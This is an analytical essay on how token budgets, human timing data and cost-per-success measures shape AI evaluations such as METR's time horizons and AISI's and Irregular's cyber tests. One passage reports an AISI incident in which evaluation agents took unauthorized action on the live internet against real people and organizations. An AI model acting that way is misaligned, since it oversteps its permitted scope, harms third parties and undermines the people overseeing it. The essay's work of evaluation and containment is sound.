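METR had a limited window in March 2026 to test Claude Mythos Preview. It added the result to its public page on May 8 and labeled the model an "early" version. METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and a private model requires extra time at the start for access controls and unfamiliar software interfaces. When there is a deadline, these delays leave less time to tune the agent, repeat broken runs or check whether the token budget was large enough.

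Early access also means testing an early version. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one completed *The Last Ones* twice as often as the older one. With only ten runs of each, chance could explain that difference. But the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's networks at the time, so a result from the first testing window might already have been out of date.

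### Runs halted for safety

Evaluators sometimes have to stop a test because it has become dangerous. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access and that some safety filters were off, to show what an attacker could do with the models. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge across several models, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

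AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work that week, after nearly two months. It had tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. Any model due for release during the pause could have had no high-risk cyber result from AISI, which is a much larger gap in the evidence than a few crashed runs.

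The new precautions may also affect later scores. Thesis9 notes that agents had no internet access at any point on Zero Energy, whereas a real attacker could look up documentation or download tools. The restriction probably makes the test somewhat harder, and it complicates comparisons with evaluations where agents were online. Real-time monitoring lets staff stop a run as soon as an agent leaves its assigned target, possibly long before anyone knows whether it would have completed the task. Runs stopped this way need their own label in the results, because the agents that go furthest beyond their instructions may also be among the most capable.

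## Time horizons measured under a token cap

A token cap also distorts a model's time horizon, a common measure of AI progress. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

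The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon may also succeed much more often on some two-hour tasks than on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

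### Fitting the curve

The evaluator needs a human completion time for each task and the model's results on it over several runs. A logistic curve then relates the two:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β*·log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time *t*. A higher *α* means a better model overall, and *β* sets how fast success falls with each doubling of task length. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the time at which log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*. At 80% the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/*β*). *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons as 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. These differ by a factor of about four, so *β* was about 0.7.

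The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. Writing for METR, one of the original paper's main authors warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model does better on tasks it solves 20% of the time.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and let difficulty vary more freely with the time humans need. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Likewise, a token cap that cuts a horizon from 5 hours to 30 minutes hides far more ability than one that cuts it from 30 minutes to 3.

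### Why a flat cap hits long tasks first

Long tasks generally take an agent more tokens, so setting the same cap on every task stops the longest ones first. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours when nothing interrupts it, with *β* = 0.7, and needs 2 million tokens for each hour of human work. The evaluator sets a cap of 5 million tokens.

| Task length | Success without a cap | Tokens needed | Success with the cap |
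|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 0.5 million | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 94% | 1 million | 94% |
| 1 hour | 89% | 2 million | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 4 million | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 8 million | 0% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 16 million | 0% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 32 million | 0% |

A logistic curve fitted to the last column, with each row weighted equally, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours instead of 8. The 80% horizon falls from 2 hours to about 1.4, although the cap changed no result on tasks of two hours or less. This happens because a smooth curve can't match the sudden drop to zero, so it starts falling too early.

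A cap of 20 million tokens would stop only the 16-hour task. The 50% horizon would then be about 5.2 hours, and the 80% horizon would stay at about 2 hours. In practice the drop is less sudden, because real tasks of the same length differ a lot in the tokens they need.

### AISI's cyber horizons at two budgets

AISI has measured 80% time horizons on its narrow cyber tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026 it estimated that the frontier horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It later estimated horizons at larger token budgets too, counting only the successes that came within each budget.

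| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 7 times |
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | 6 times |

The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. If the horizon doubled every 5 months under the lower cap, for example, it would double about every 3 months under the higher one, and grow about 14-fold in a year instead of 5-fold.

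The choice of token cap seems to matter more than the inclusion of any single model, though the two comparisons cover different periods. When AISI recalculated its 4.7-month estimate leaving out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation, and AISI has few human timings for its six tasks of eight hours or more. McFadyen and colleagues found that success on AISI's tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably raise the horizon again. It seems safest to conclude that the frontier horizon at 50 million tokens is near or above 12 hours.

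Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar effect when it applied METR's method to offensive security tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

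### Why AISI keeps a low cap

Despite these results, AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its main series because a logistic fit needs failures. If a model solves nearly everything, including the longest tasks, success hardly falls with task length and *β* is close to zero. The horizon, which depends on *α*/*β*, then becomes huge or meaningless. AISI reported in May 2026 that without the cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. Its later estimates at 50 million tokens used a penalized fit, which discourages extreme values of *α* and *β*, so those estimates depend partly on the penalty.

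The low cap and a deliberately simple scaffold keep success rates low enough to compare models. AISI also includes the token budget in its claims. For example, it says that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on similar cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. This is a reasonable way to track progress, provided that nobody uses the number to estimate what a well-funded attacker could get from the model. However, it understates progress, because a fixed low cap hides more of what newer models can do.

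Longer tasks would be a better remedy, and AISI is building harder tests, but such tasks are expensive. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the original paper, estimated that timing humans on METR's main set of tasks cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Creating the tasks cost even more.

### How many tokens an hour of human work takes

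AISI's two horizons imply a relationship between budget and task length. If the tokens needed grow as the horizon raised to a power *b*, then 20 times the tokens for 7 times the horizon gives

*b* = ln 20 / ln 7 ≈ 1.5.

The value is about 1.7 for the single model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours, and about 1.3 for the Lyptus figures. In both cases, the budget had to grow faster than the horizon.

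This number measures something different from the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 that AISI fitted across individual tasks, so the two need not conflict. The task-level fit uses the successful run that took the fewest tokens on each task, by any model tested. A horizon describes one model's typical success rate, so the token budget also has to cover runs that use more tokens. Longer tasks are also harder in ways that more tokens don't fix. If tokens were the only obstacle and *b* were 1, a budget 20 times larger would have let models do tasks 20 times as long, but the horizon rose only sevenfold.

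AISI's round figures are harder to explain. Taken literally, its rule of thumb means that an hour-long task takes 1,000 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which makes *b* about 1.7. Going from an hour-long task to a 40-hour one makes it about 1.9. AISI doesn't specify which quantity it raised to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. The surrounding text is about the compute a task needs, which suggests that it was human time. If it was tokens, *b* would be between 1.0 and 1.4, which is closer to 1.7 and 1.9 but still too low. The rule of thumb may be very rough, or it may describe typical runs rather than those that use the fewest tokens.

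The fit could also be too low because the successes exclude runs that would have needed more tokens than the evaluator allowed. These runs are mostly on long tasks, so leaving them out flattens the fitted line.

Results on mathematics problems give some independent support for a power *b* below 1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the tokens that models used per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers. It tested a prediction that *b* would be above 1, but most of the fitted values were below 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the 90% confidence intervals were entirely below 1. The analysis included only problems that each model already solved fairly reliably, so it doesn't show what happens at the edge of a model's ability, where a horizon lies.

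The choice of *b* matters a lot when planning a test on longer tasks. Going from one-hour to 40-hour tasks multiplies the tokens needed by 13 if *b* is 0.7, by 40 if it is 1, and by about 250 if it is 1.5.

### METR's budgets

METR tries to set its limits high enough that they don't affect the result. According to METR's (2026) review of capability metrics, the original paper gave models enough tokens "to reach a plateau in success rate". METR adds that such a score has no clear definition if success never levels off. Rein said in September 2025 that the limit was about 8 million tokens and that METR tells the model about it through the scaffold. After its six runs per task, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens.

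Whether 8 million tokens is enough depends on the length of the task. If a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens, the limit covers tasks of up to 8 hours when *b* is 1, but only 4 hours when *b* is 1.5. A limit that was generous for the models of early 2025, with horizons of about an hour, could easily be too tight for models with horizons of many hours, so METR's check on each new model is important.

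METR faces the same shortage of long tasks as AISI. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A month later, it described even the larger suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). AISI responded to the shortage with a low token cap, while METR keeps its high limits and warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's approach does not deliberately understate models' abilities, but it gives no usable number for the strongest models.

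Time horizon estimates below 16 hours can also be very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval reflects the limited sample of tasks and runs, but not how the result might have changed with a different token budget.

### The human side of the scale

A horizon also depends on how long humans take to complete the tasks, and unfinished runs are a problem in that data too. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, typically with about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts and leaves out the failures.

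Suppose four experts try a task. Two succeed, after 2 hours and 4 hours, and the other two stop at 6 hours without a solution. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the successful times, √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 hours. But the two failures are censored runs, since those experts would have needed more than 6 hours. A Kaplan–Meier estimate uses that information and gives a median of 4 hours.

Rein, of METR, concedes that such an analysis would increase the estimated task lengths. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and Rein adds that using them properly would require more attempts per task. If people fail more often on long tasks, correcting for this would raise the horizons of the newest models most. METR also sees an error in the opposite direction. Its times probably overstate how long an experienced insider would need, because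 its contractors lack a regular employee's background.

Many of the longer tasks have no usable human timing. The suite includes 66 software actions that take less than a minute and 162 longer tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reuses METR's data, has human timings for only 96 of the 162. METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks for the rest. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and uses estimates for the others. Such estimates can change a lot, as AISI's did for *The Last Ones*.

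### Budgets in proportion to human cost

An evaluator could set a separate spending cap for each task, equal to the cost of paying a person to do it or to a fixed fraction of that cost. In its review of metrics, METR calls equal spending on the agent and the person a natural choice because the result is easy to interpret. Its newer "expenditure horizon" also compares agents and people at equal budgets.

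The table shows how far a flat cap is from this rule, assuming an expert costs $100 an hour and tokens cost about $85 per 100 million, which is what AISI paid for Opus 4.6.

| Task length | Human cost | 2.5-million cap as a share of it | 50-million cap as a share of it | Tokens for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.67 | 128% | 2,550% | 2 million |
| 1 hour | $100 | 2.1% | 43% | 118 million |
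| 8 hours | $800 | 0.3% | 5.3% | 940 million |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | 0.05% | 1.1% | 4.7 billion |

Under either flat cap, the agent can spend more than a person would cost on a one-minute task, but only about 1% of the human cost or less on a week-long one. A proportional budget removes this imbalance. It gives long tasks enough tokens if the number they need grows no faster than human time. If *b* is 1.5, the number grows faster, and a proportional budget that was just sufficient for one-hour tasks would be about six times too small for 40-hour ones.

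Under this rule, errors in the human times affect the budget as well as the scale, so an evaluator who underestimates a task's length also gives the agent too little to spend on it. Token prices also fall, so the same dollar budget buys more tokens each year, which can raise the horizon of an unchanged model. To track progress over time, an evaluator would have to fix the prices or report both versions.

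Comparing the agent's cost with a person's also helps explain why agents have become more expensive to run. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates two causes. Models may be doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or their cost may have risen relative to a person's for the same task. Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, which could continue without making AI less competitive with human labor. The post illustrates the distinction with invented curves rather than measurements.

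Ord has drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from the curves METR published of time horizon against cost for several models. In a reply to Greenblatt, Ord pointed out that each model's horizon rises steeply at first, then levels off, and that the cost at which it levels off can increase from one model to the next, even per hour of human work. Such increases could eventually make long tasks too expensive to hand to an agent.

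But METR's curves show what happens when an evaluator cuts agents off early, as Greenblatt replied and Ord accepted. GPT-5, for example, left part of the work until its budget had nearly run out, so it looks worse at low budgets than it would if it had planned for them. To settle the question, evaluators would have to run agents separately at each budget, with a setup adapted to that budget.

Each cause contributed to AISI's cyber result. The frontier horizon became 7 times longer, while the cap per hour of horizon nearly tripled, from 1.25 million to about 3.6 million tokens. At the Opus 4.6 price, the larger cap costs about $3 per hour of human work, or 3% of what the expert in the table would cost.

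## Cost per success and other measures that include spending

An attacker whose agent fails can often just run it again. What matters then is how much all the attempts cost before one of them works. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring this as the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If every attempt has a spending cap of *b*, this is

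cost per success = *c*(*b*)/*p*(*b*)

Here *c*(*b*) is the mean cost per attempt, counting failed attempts, and *p*(*b*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds within the cap. A success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so an attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds can expect to spend *c*/*p*.

Irregular gives two examples from its own cyber challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Mean cost of a run | Mean cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
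|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge with a success rate of only 1.7% as practically solved, because many attackers could afford the average cost of $224 per success. This is persuasive for an attacker who can retry freely, but the cost varies widely. About half of such attackers would succeed for $155 or less, while one in twenty would have to spend more than about $670.

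The estimates can also be very rough when successes are rare. A rate of 4.16% is about one success in 24 runs. If that were all the data, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from about $190 to $38,000.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, had already used the same ratio for models that answer questions. They calculate it for each problem, and it is infinite if the model never solves the problem. To keep averages finite, they add a human expert as a fallback, so a problem's cost is the lowest price of a correct answer from any model or the expert. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) avoids infinite values by inverting the ratio and counting successful exploits per $1,000. On the paper's set of 869 software flaws, GPT-5.5 produced 4.19 successful exploits per $1,000, or one for every $239.

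### The cheapest cap

The cost per success depends on the cap at which the evaluator stops each run. AISI and Irregular calculated it at a range of caps for some of their harder cyber tasks and found a U-shaped curve. With a very low cap, almost no run gets far enough to succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the cap rises, then climbs again once most of the extra money goes to runs that are stuck or have already made a fatal mistake.

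An invented example with 100 attempts at one task shows where the lowest point is. Runs end only when they succeed or reach the cap. For simplicity, all the successes in each row come just as the runs reach that row's cap.

| Cap | Extra spending | Extra successes | Cost per extra success | Total successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,000 | 2 | $500 | 2 | $500 |
| $20 | $980 | 10 | $98 | 12 | $165 |
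| $30 | $880 | 12 | $73 | 24 | $119 |
| $40 | $760 | 4 | $190 | 28 | $129 |
| $50 | $720 | 2 | $360 | 30 | $145 |
| $100 | $3,500 | 2 | $1,750 | 32 | $245 |

Going from $20 to $30 buys successes at $73 each when the average so far is $165, so the average falls. Going from $30 to $40 buys them at $190 each, which pulls the average up from $119. More generally, if a slightly higher cap adds Δ*c* to the mean cost and Δ*p* to the chance of success, the cost per success falls exactly when

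Δ*p*/Δ*c* > *p*/*c*.

An attacker who wants to save money should therefore continue a run as long as the next dollar adds more to the chance of success than the average dollar spent on that run so far, and then start a new run. In the example, that means stopping each run at $30.

Irregular's network challenge seems to have had a cap far above this point. Its successful runs cost $7.15 on average, but the average across all runs was $40.18 because failures continued for up to 1,000 turns. If every success had cost about $7.15, stopping all runs at that amount would have cut the cost per success from $965 to roughly $170.

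The cap with the lowest cost per success is a poor choice for finding out what a model can do, however. If the evaluator adds a second task, on which 10 of 100 attempts succeed, each after $80 of spending, the lowest cost per success for the two tasks together is still at a cap of $30. The second task has no successes at that cap, although an attacker who let runs continue to $80 could expect one success for every $800 spent. Real evaluations could miss successes this way, since agents solved some of AISI's tasks only after 10 million tokens.

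In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash three times on each of the 39 Cybench hacking challenges with a cap of $2.10 per run, then replayed the same runs as if the cap had been $0.80.

| Cap | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 | $0.34 |
| $2.10 | 86.4% | $48.88 | $0.48 |

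The paper reports figures three times as high, $1.03 and $1.45, because it divides the cost of all three repeats by the number of challenges solved in one. The lower cap is cheaper per success, but it loses about 12 successful runs, which cost roughly $1.50 each. An assessment of danger should still count a successful attack that costs $1.50 instead of 34 cents.

An evaluator has to test caps above the one with the lowest cost per success in order to identify it, so at least some runs need a high cap. It makes sense to do those runs first, calculate the cost per success at different caps for each task separately, and report the cap with the lowest cost per success as an estimate of what an economical attacker would do.

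### When no run succeeds

When no run succeeds, the cost per success has no finite estimate, but evaluators can still calculate a lower limit for it. If a model fails in all 20 runs at $10 each, its true success rate could be as high as 13.9%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row 5% of the time (0.861²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a success would cost about $72 on average ($10/0.139). So after spending $200 without a success, the evaluator can't rule out that an attacker would spend only about $72 per success.

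For larger numbers of runs, the upper limit on the success rate after *n* failures is about 3/*n*, so the lowest plausible cost per success is about a third of the money spent. To rule out a cost per success below $1,000, an evaluator has to spend about $3,000 on a task without a success. Doing this for all 71 tasks in AISI's capture-the-flag suite would cost over $200,000. Five runs per task at AISI's average of $10 rule out very little, since five failures are compatible with a cost per success as low as about $22.

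Irregular treats a task with no successes as a likely boundary of the model's capability, and any nonzero success rate as a matter of cost. But luck can easily determine whether an evaluation records any successes. A model with the 1.7% success rate from Irregular's first example would fail 20 times in a row 71% of the time, so an evaluation with only 20 attempts would probably have reported a boundary where Irregular found a practically solved task. Irregular does recommend stating how much an evaluator spent before giving up, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

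The limit applies only to runs with the same cap. Twenty failures at $10 say nothing about what a $100 run would do.

Refusals make the calculation meaningless. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its runs in Kassianik and colleagues' test, at a total cost of $1.64. The formula would give a minimum cost per success of about 55 cents, which has nothing to do with the model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 runs and succeeded in the other 11. Because refusals cost almost nothing, its cost per success was 14 cents, the lowest in the study. GPT-5.5 succeeded in ten times as many runs, but its cost per success was 39 cents.

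### What the measure assumes

Converting a success rate *p* into an expected 1/*p* attempts per success assumes that every attempt has the same chance of succeeding. This is nearly true of repeated runs on one task from the same starting point, but not of runs on different targets. An average of 1.7% could mean that attempts succeed 3.4% of the time against half of the targets and never against the other half. An attacker who will accept any target can still expect to pay $224 per success by spreading attempts over many of them, but one who wants a particular company has a 50% chance of never getting in, however much they spend. An attacker could also improve the chances of later runs by giving them notes on what earlier runs tried.

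The attacker also has to recognize a success, which is usually easy in hacking. Where checking is expensive, cost per success should include the cost of the checks. If each attempt in the 1.7% example needed a $1,000 laboratory test, a success would cost about $59,000, and the price of tokens would hardly matter. Voting among several answers is a weak substitute for checking. Erol and colleagues tested votes among three or four answers on six sets of questions and found no saving on any of them.

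Cost per success also assumes that failed attempts bring no penalty. Irregular says that its measure suits attackers who go after many targets, can try again and face few consequences. It says the measure is much less suited to a state-backed group targeting one sensitive system, because a single failure may alert the defenders and close off the way in. The AI Security Institute's older simulated networks couldn't show this effect because they had no defenders.

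The formula itself doesn't register detection. If each failed attempt has a probability *d* of closing off the target for good, the chance of ever succeeding against it is

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* = 1.7% and *d* = 5%, this is only 26%. Yet the cost per success over many targets is still $224, because the attacker also stops paying for runs against targets that have closed. But each success now uses up about four targets and involves about three detections. If each detection costs the attacker $10,000 in lost equipment and access, this adds almost $29,000 to the cost of a success.

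Prices are the least stable part of the calculation. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token run on an AISI network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, DeepSeek would have a lower cost per success than Opus even if it succeeded only a fiftieth as often, though not on tasks it can't do at all. Erol and colleagues found that, for models from May 2024 to February 2025, the cost of a correct answer halved about every 2.6 months on one set of mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on a harder one. Irregular suggests rerunning tests regularly or giving token counts alongside dollar figures, so that readers can apply current prices.

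Most published figures also leave out some costs. Kassianik and colleagues, for example, count model tokens and paid lookups but exclude servers and the time people spend reviewing results.

### Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra

On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, Constantin reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's solves and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's. The fastest run cost an estimated $50. For a model that never fails, the cost per success is the mean cost of a run, so the median is a reasonable substitute unless a few runs were very expensive. GPT-6 Astra's interrupted twelfth run should also count toward its total cost. If that run cost as much as a typical solve, including it would raise the cost per success from $429 to about $468.

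GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the network, so its cost per success is unknown and possibly infinite. GPT-6 Astra's was a few hundred dollars, a drop that no price cut could have produced. Cost per success also captures the later drop from $429 to $168, which a success rate misses because both models in that comparison succeeded in every run that finished. These figures cover model usage against a network that no security staff were monitoring, so they are closer to a minimum than to the price of a real break-in.

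Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and devices with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular adds that, assuming both models had the same price per token, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were "substantially less expensive".

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much for GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, up from $4 and $20. A successful run was cheaper for a paying user only if it used less than 40% as many tokens. In the report's coding tests, GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol and cost about the same. If hacking is similar, most of the saving Irregular found would disappear at real prices.

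Irregular's comparison also leaves out the cost of failed runs, so its figures can be far below the full cost per success. In its own network example, a successful run cost $7.15, but the cost per success was $965 with failed runs included. GPT-6 Astra failed less often than the other model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, so the full cost per success may well have fallen by more than the cost of a successful run. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group, "Elite", and Irregular doesn't say how much it spent on them.

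### Other ways to combine score and spending

METR compares several measures, including cost per success, in its July 2026 review. The simplest is the score at a fixed level of spending, which most evaluations report. In the invented example above, the model scores 24% at $30. Like any capped score, this can mislead if the score would still rise with more spending.

An evaluator can instead fix the score and measure how much it costs to reach. The same model needs a cap of $20 to succeed 12% of the time. This approach works well for tracking how fast an existing ability is getting cheaper, and METR puts cost-of-pass in the same category. The approach works less well for new abilities, because a new model may reach a score that its predecessor couldn't have reached at any price.

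Returns to spending are the slope of the curve. In the example, doubling the cap from $20 to $40 adds 16 percentage points, but doubling it from $50 to $100 adds only 2. Kassianik and colleagues found that returns also differ between kinds of work. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained about 10 points on hacking challenges when its cap rose from $0.80 to $2.10, but less than 1 point on investigating past intrusions when its cap doubled from $2.10 to $4.20. The slope shows whether more money would help, but not how capable the model is, since a weak model and a strong one can improve at the same rate.

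METR's remaining measures compare the agent with a person. One is the ratio between a human's and an agent's cost of reaching the same score. Another is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same amount. The agent achieves more than the human only on budgets below it.

### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon to measure how much agents could speed up AI research. It tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes.

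To estimate the human effort involved, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had an AI model judge the work behind each record. Its estimate was about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six agents then started from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 for tokens and computing time. METR reran their solutions many times because chance variation in timing can look like an improvement.

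GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no improvement, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and a real speedup of about 1.5%, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.5. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and dismissed much of the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

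If an agent outperforms a human over the first $3,000 of spending, a research company might try to run it repeatedly instead of hiring anyone. According to METR, this fails because agents find only certain kinds of improvement, and once those are gone, another run has little left to find. Restarting works for an attacker who needs only one success, but not for a researcher who needs each success to be new.

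The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest assumed cost GPT-5.5 ranks ahead of Opus 4.8. The $14,400 is also more than METR spent on any run, so the calculation presumably relies on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more with further spending. METR expects rankings to be more reliable than dollar values, which seems right for large gaps but not for these two models.

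Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 graphics processors. METR doubts that a cheaper setup would change the horizons much. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points to two larger gaps. METR didn't test the newest models of the time, such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it measured agents working alone, although researchers usually work alongside them.

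The measure also stops working when the risk is greatest, because once an agent beats people at every budget, the two curves never cross and there is no horizon to report. METR notes that if this happened across frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions. Evaluators could still use the ratio of human to agent cost at that point.

Comparing an agent's cost with that of human researchers is the right kind of measure for whether AI can take over AI research, because companies choose between hiring people and running agents. This comparison is much less useful for cyberattacks or weapons. A criminal with no skills or contacts can't hire an expert hacker at the market rate, so an agent that costs more than the expert could still make possible an attack that would not otherwise happen.

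For those risks, the most direct measure is the chance that an attacker with a given sum succeeds at least once. With a budget of *B*, this is approximately

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*B*/*c*).

An attacker with $500 would have an 89% chance of solving Irregular's cryptography challenge and about a 40% chance of solving the network challenge. The evaluator should calculate this probability for several per-run caps and use the highest result, since an attacker can choose between a few long runs and many short ones. If only one attempt is possible before the defenders react, the evaluator should use the success rate of a single run at a high cap.

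## How much spending to assume when judging a risk threshold

A developer has to decide whether a model crosses a risk threshold, but an agent test can give a different success rate at every budget. If the threshold were a 20% success rate, the model in AISI's example would be below it with 2 million tokens (5%) and could be above it with 50 million (30%). Both measurements are correct, so someone has to decide which budget to use when applying the threshold.

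### Why a failure proves less than a success

The success curve never falls as the budget grows, so the success rate under a cap *C* is a minimum for any larger budget *B*:

*S*(*B*) ≥ *S*(*C*) if *B* ≥ *C*.

If a model reaches the threshold under a low spending cap, it would also reach it with more money, so evaluators don't need to estimate how much attackers can spend. If it falls short, the result doesn't show whether a larger budget would be enough. In a few tests, such as the redshift task described earlier, agents did worse with more time, but an attacker who notices this can stop the runs sooner.

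OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, notes, however, that some evaluations can help rule a capability out, even though passing them doesn't prove that the model has it. This seems true of proxies, which are easier or narrower than the real attack. A model that can't exploit a known flaw in a practice program probably can't find and exploit an unknown one in a web browser.

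Failing an easy proxy test suggests that a model would fail harder tasks only if it failed for lack of ability. If it ran out of tokens, the failure rules out nothing. A proxy test that a developer uses to clear a model therefore needs a generous token budget, although evaluators are most tempted to save money on cheap first-stage tests.

### Budgets in the developers' policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says evaluations should come close to measuring everything the attacker in its threat model could get the AI to do. OpenAI commits to testing with the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the tests should also allow for attackers who retrain the model. The framework treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

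These commitments imply a large budget, but OpenAI's evaluation rules and cyber thresholds don't set one in tokens, hours or dollars. OpenAI does consider cost when choosing which risks to track. A risk qualifies only if the harm wasn't already possible with existing tools at the same scale, for the same attacker or at the same cost. The "Critical" cyber threshold has no such condition. A model meets it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. Read literally, this covers a model that costs $10 million to run for each flaw as well as one that costs $10, although an attacker with $10 million could hire many people to do the work instead.

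OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes slightly closer to specifying a budget. Its middle cyber tier describes a model that substantially helps "small organizations", which presumably can't spend millions on one target. OpenAI also applies safety margins, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a different kind of margin, letting the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. But a large gap in percentage points can be cheap to close. In AISI's example, each doubling of the token budget adds about 5.4 percentage points, so a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens would need about 8.3 doublings, to roughly 650 million tokens, to reach a 50% threshold. At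 the $85 per 100 million tokens that AISI paid for Opus 4.6, that is about $550 per attempt, though the trend might not continue that far.

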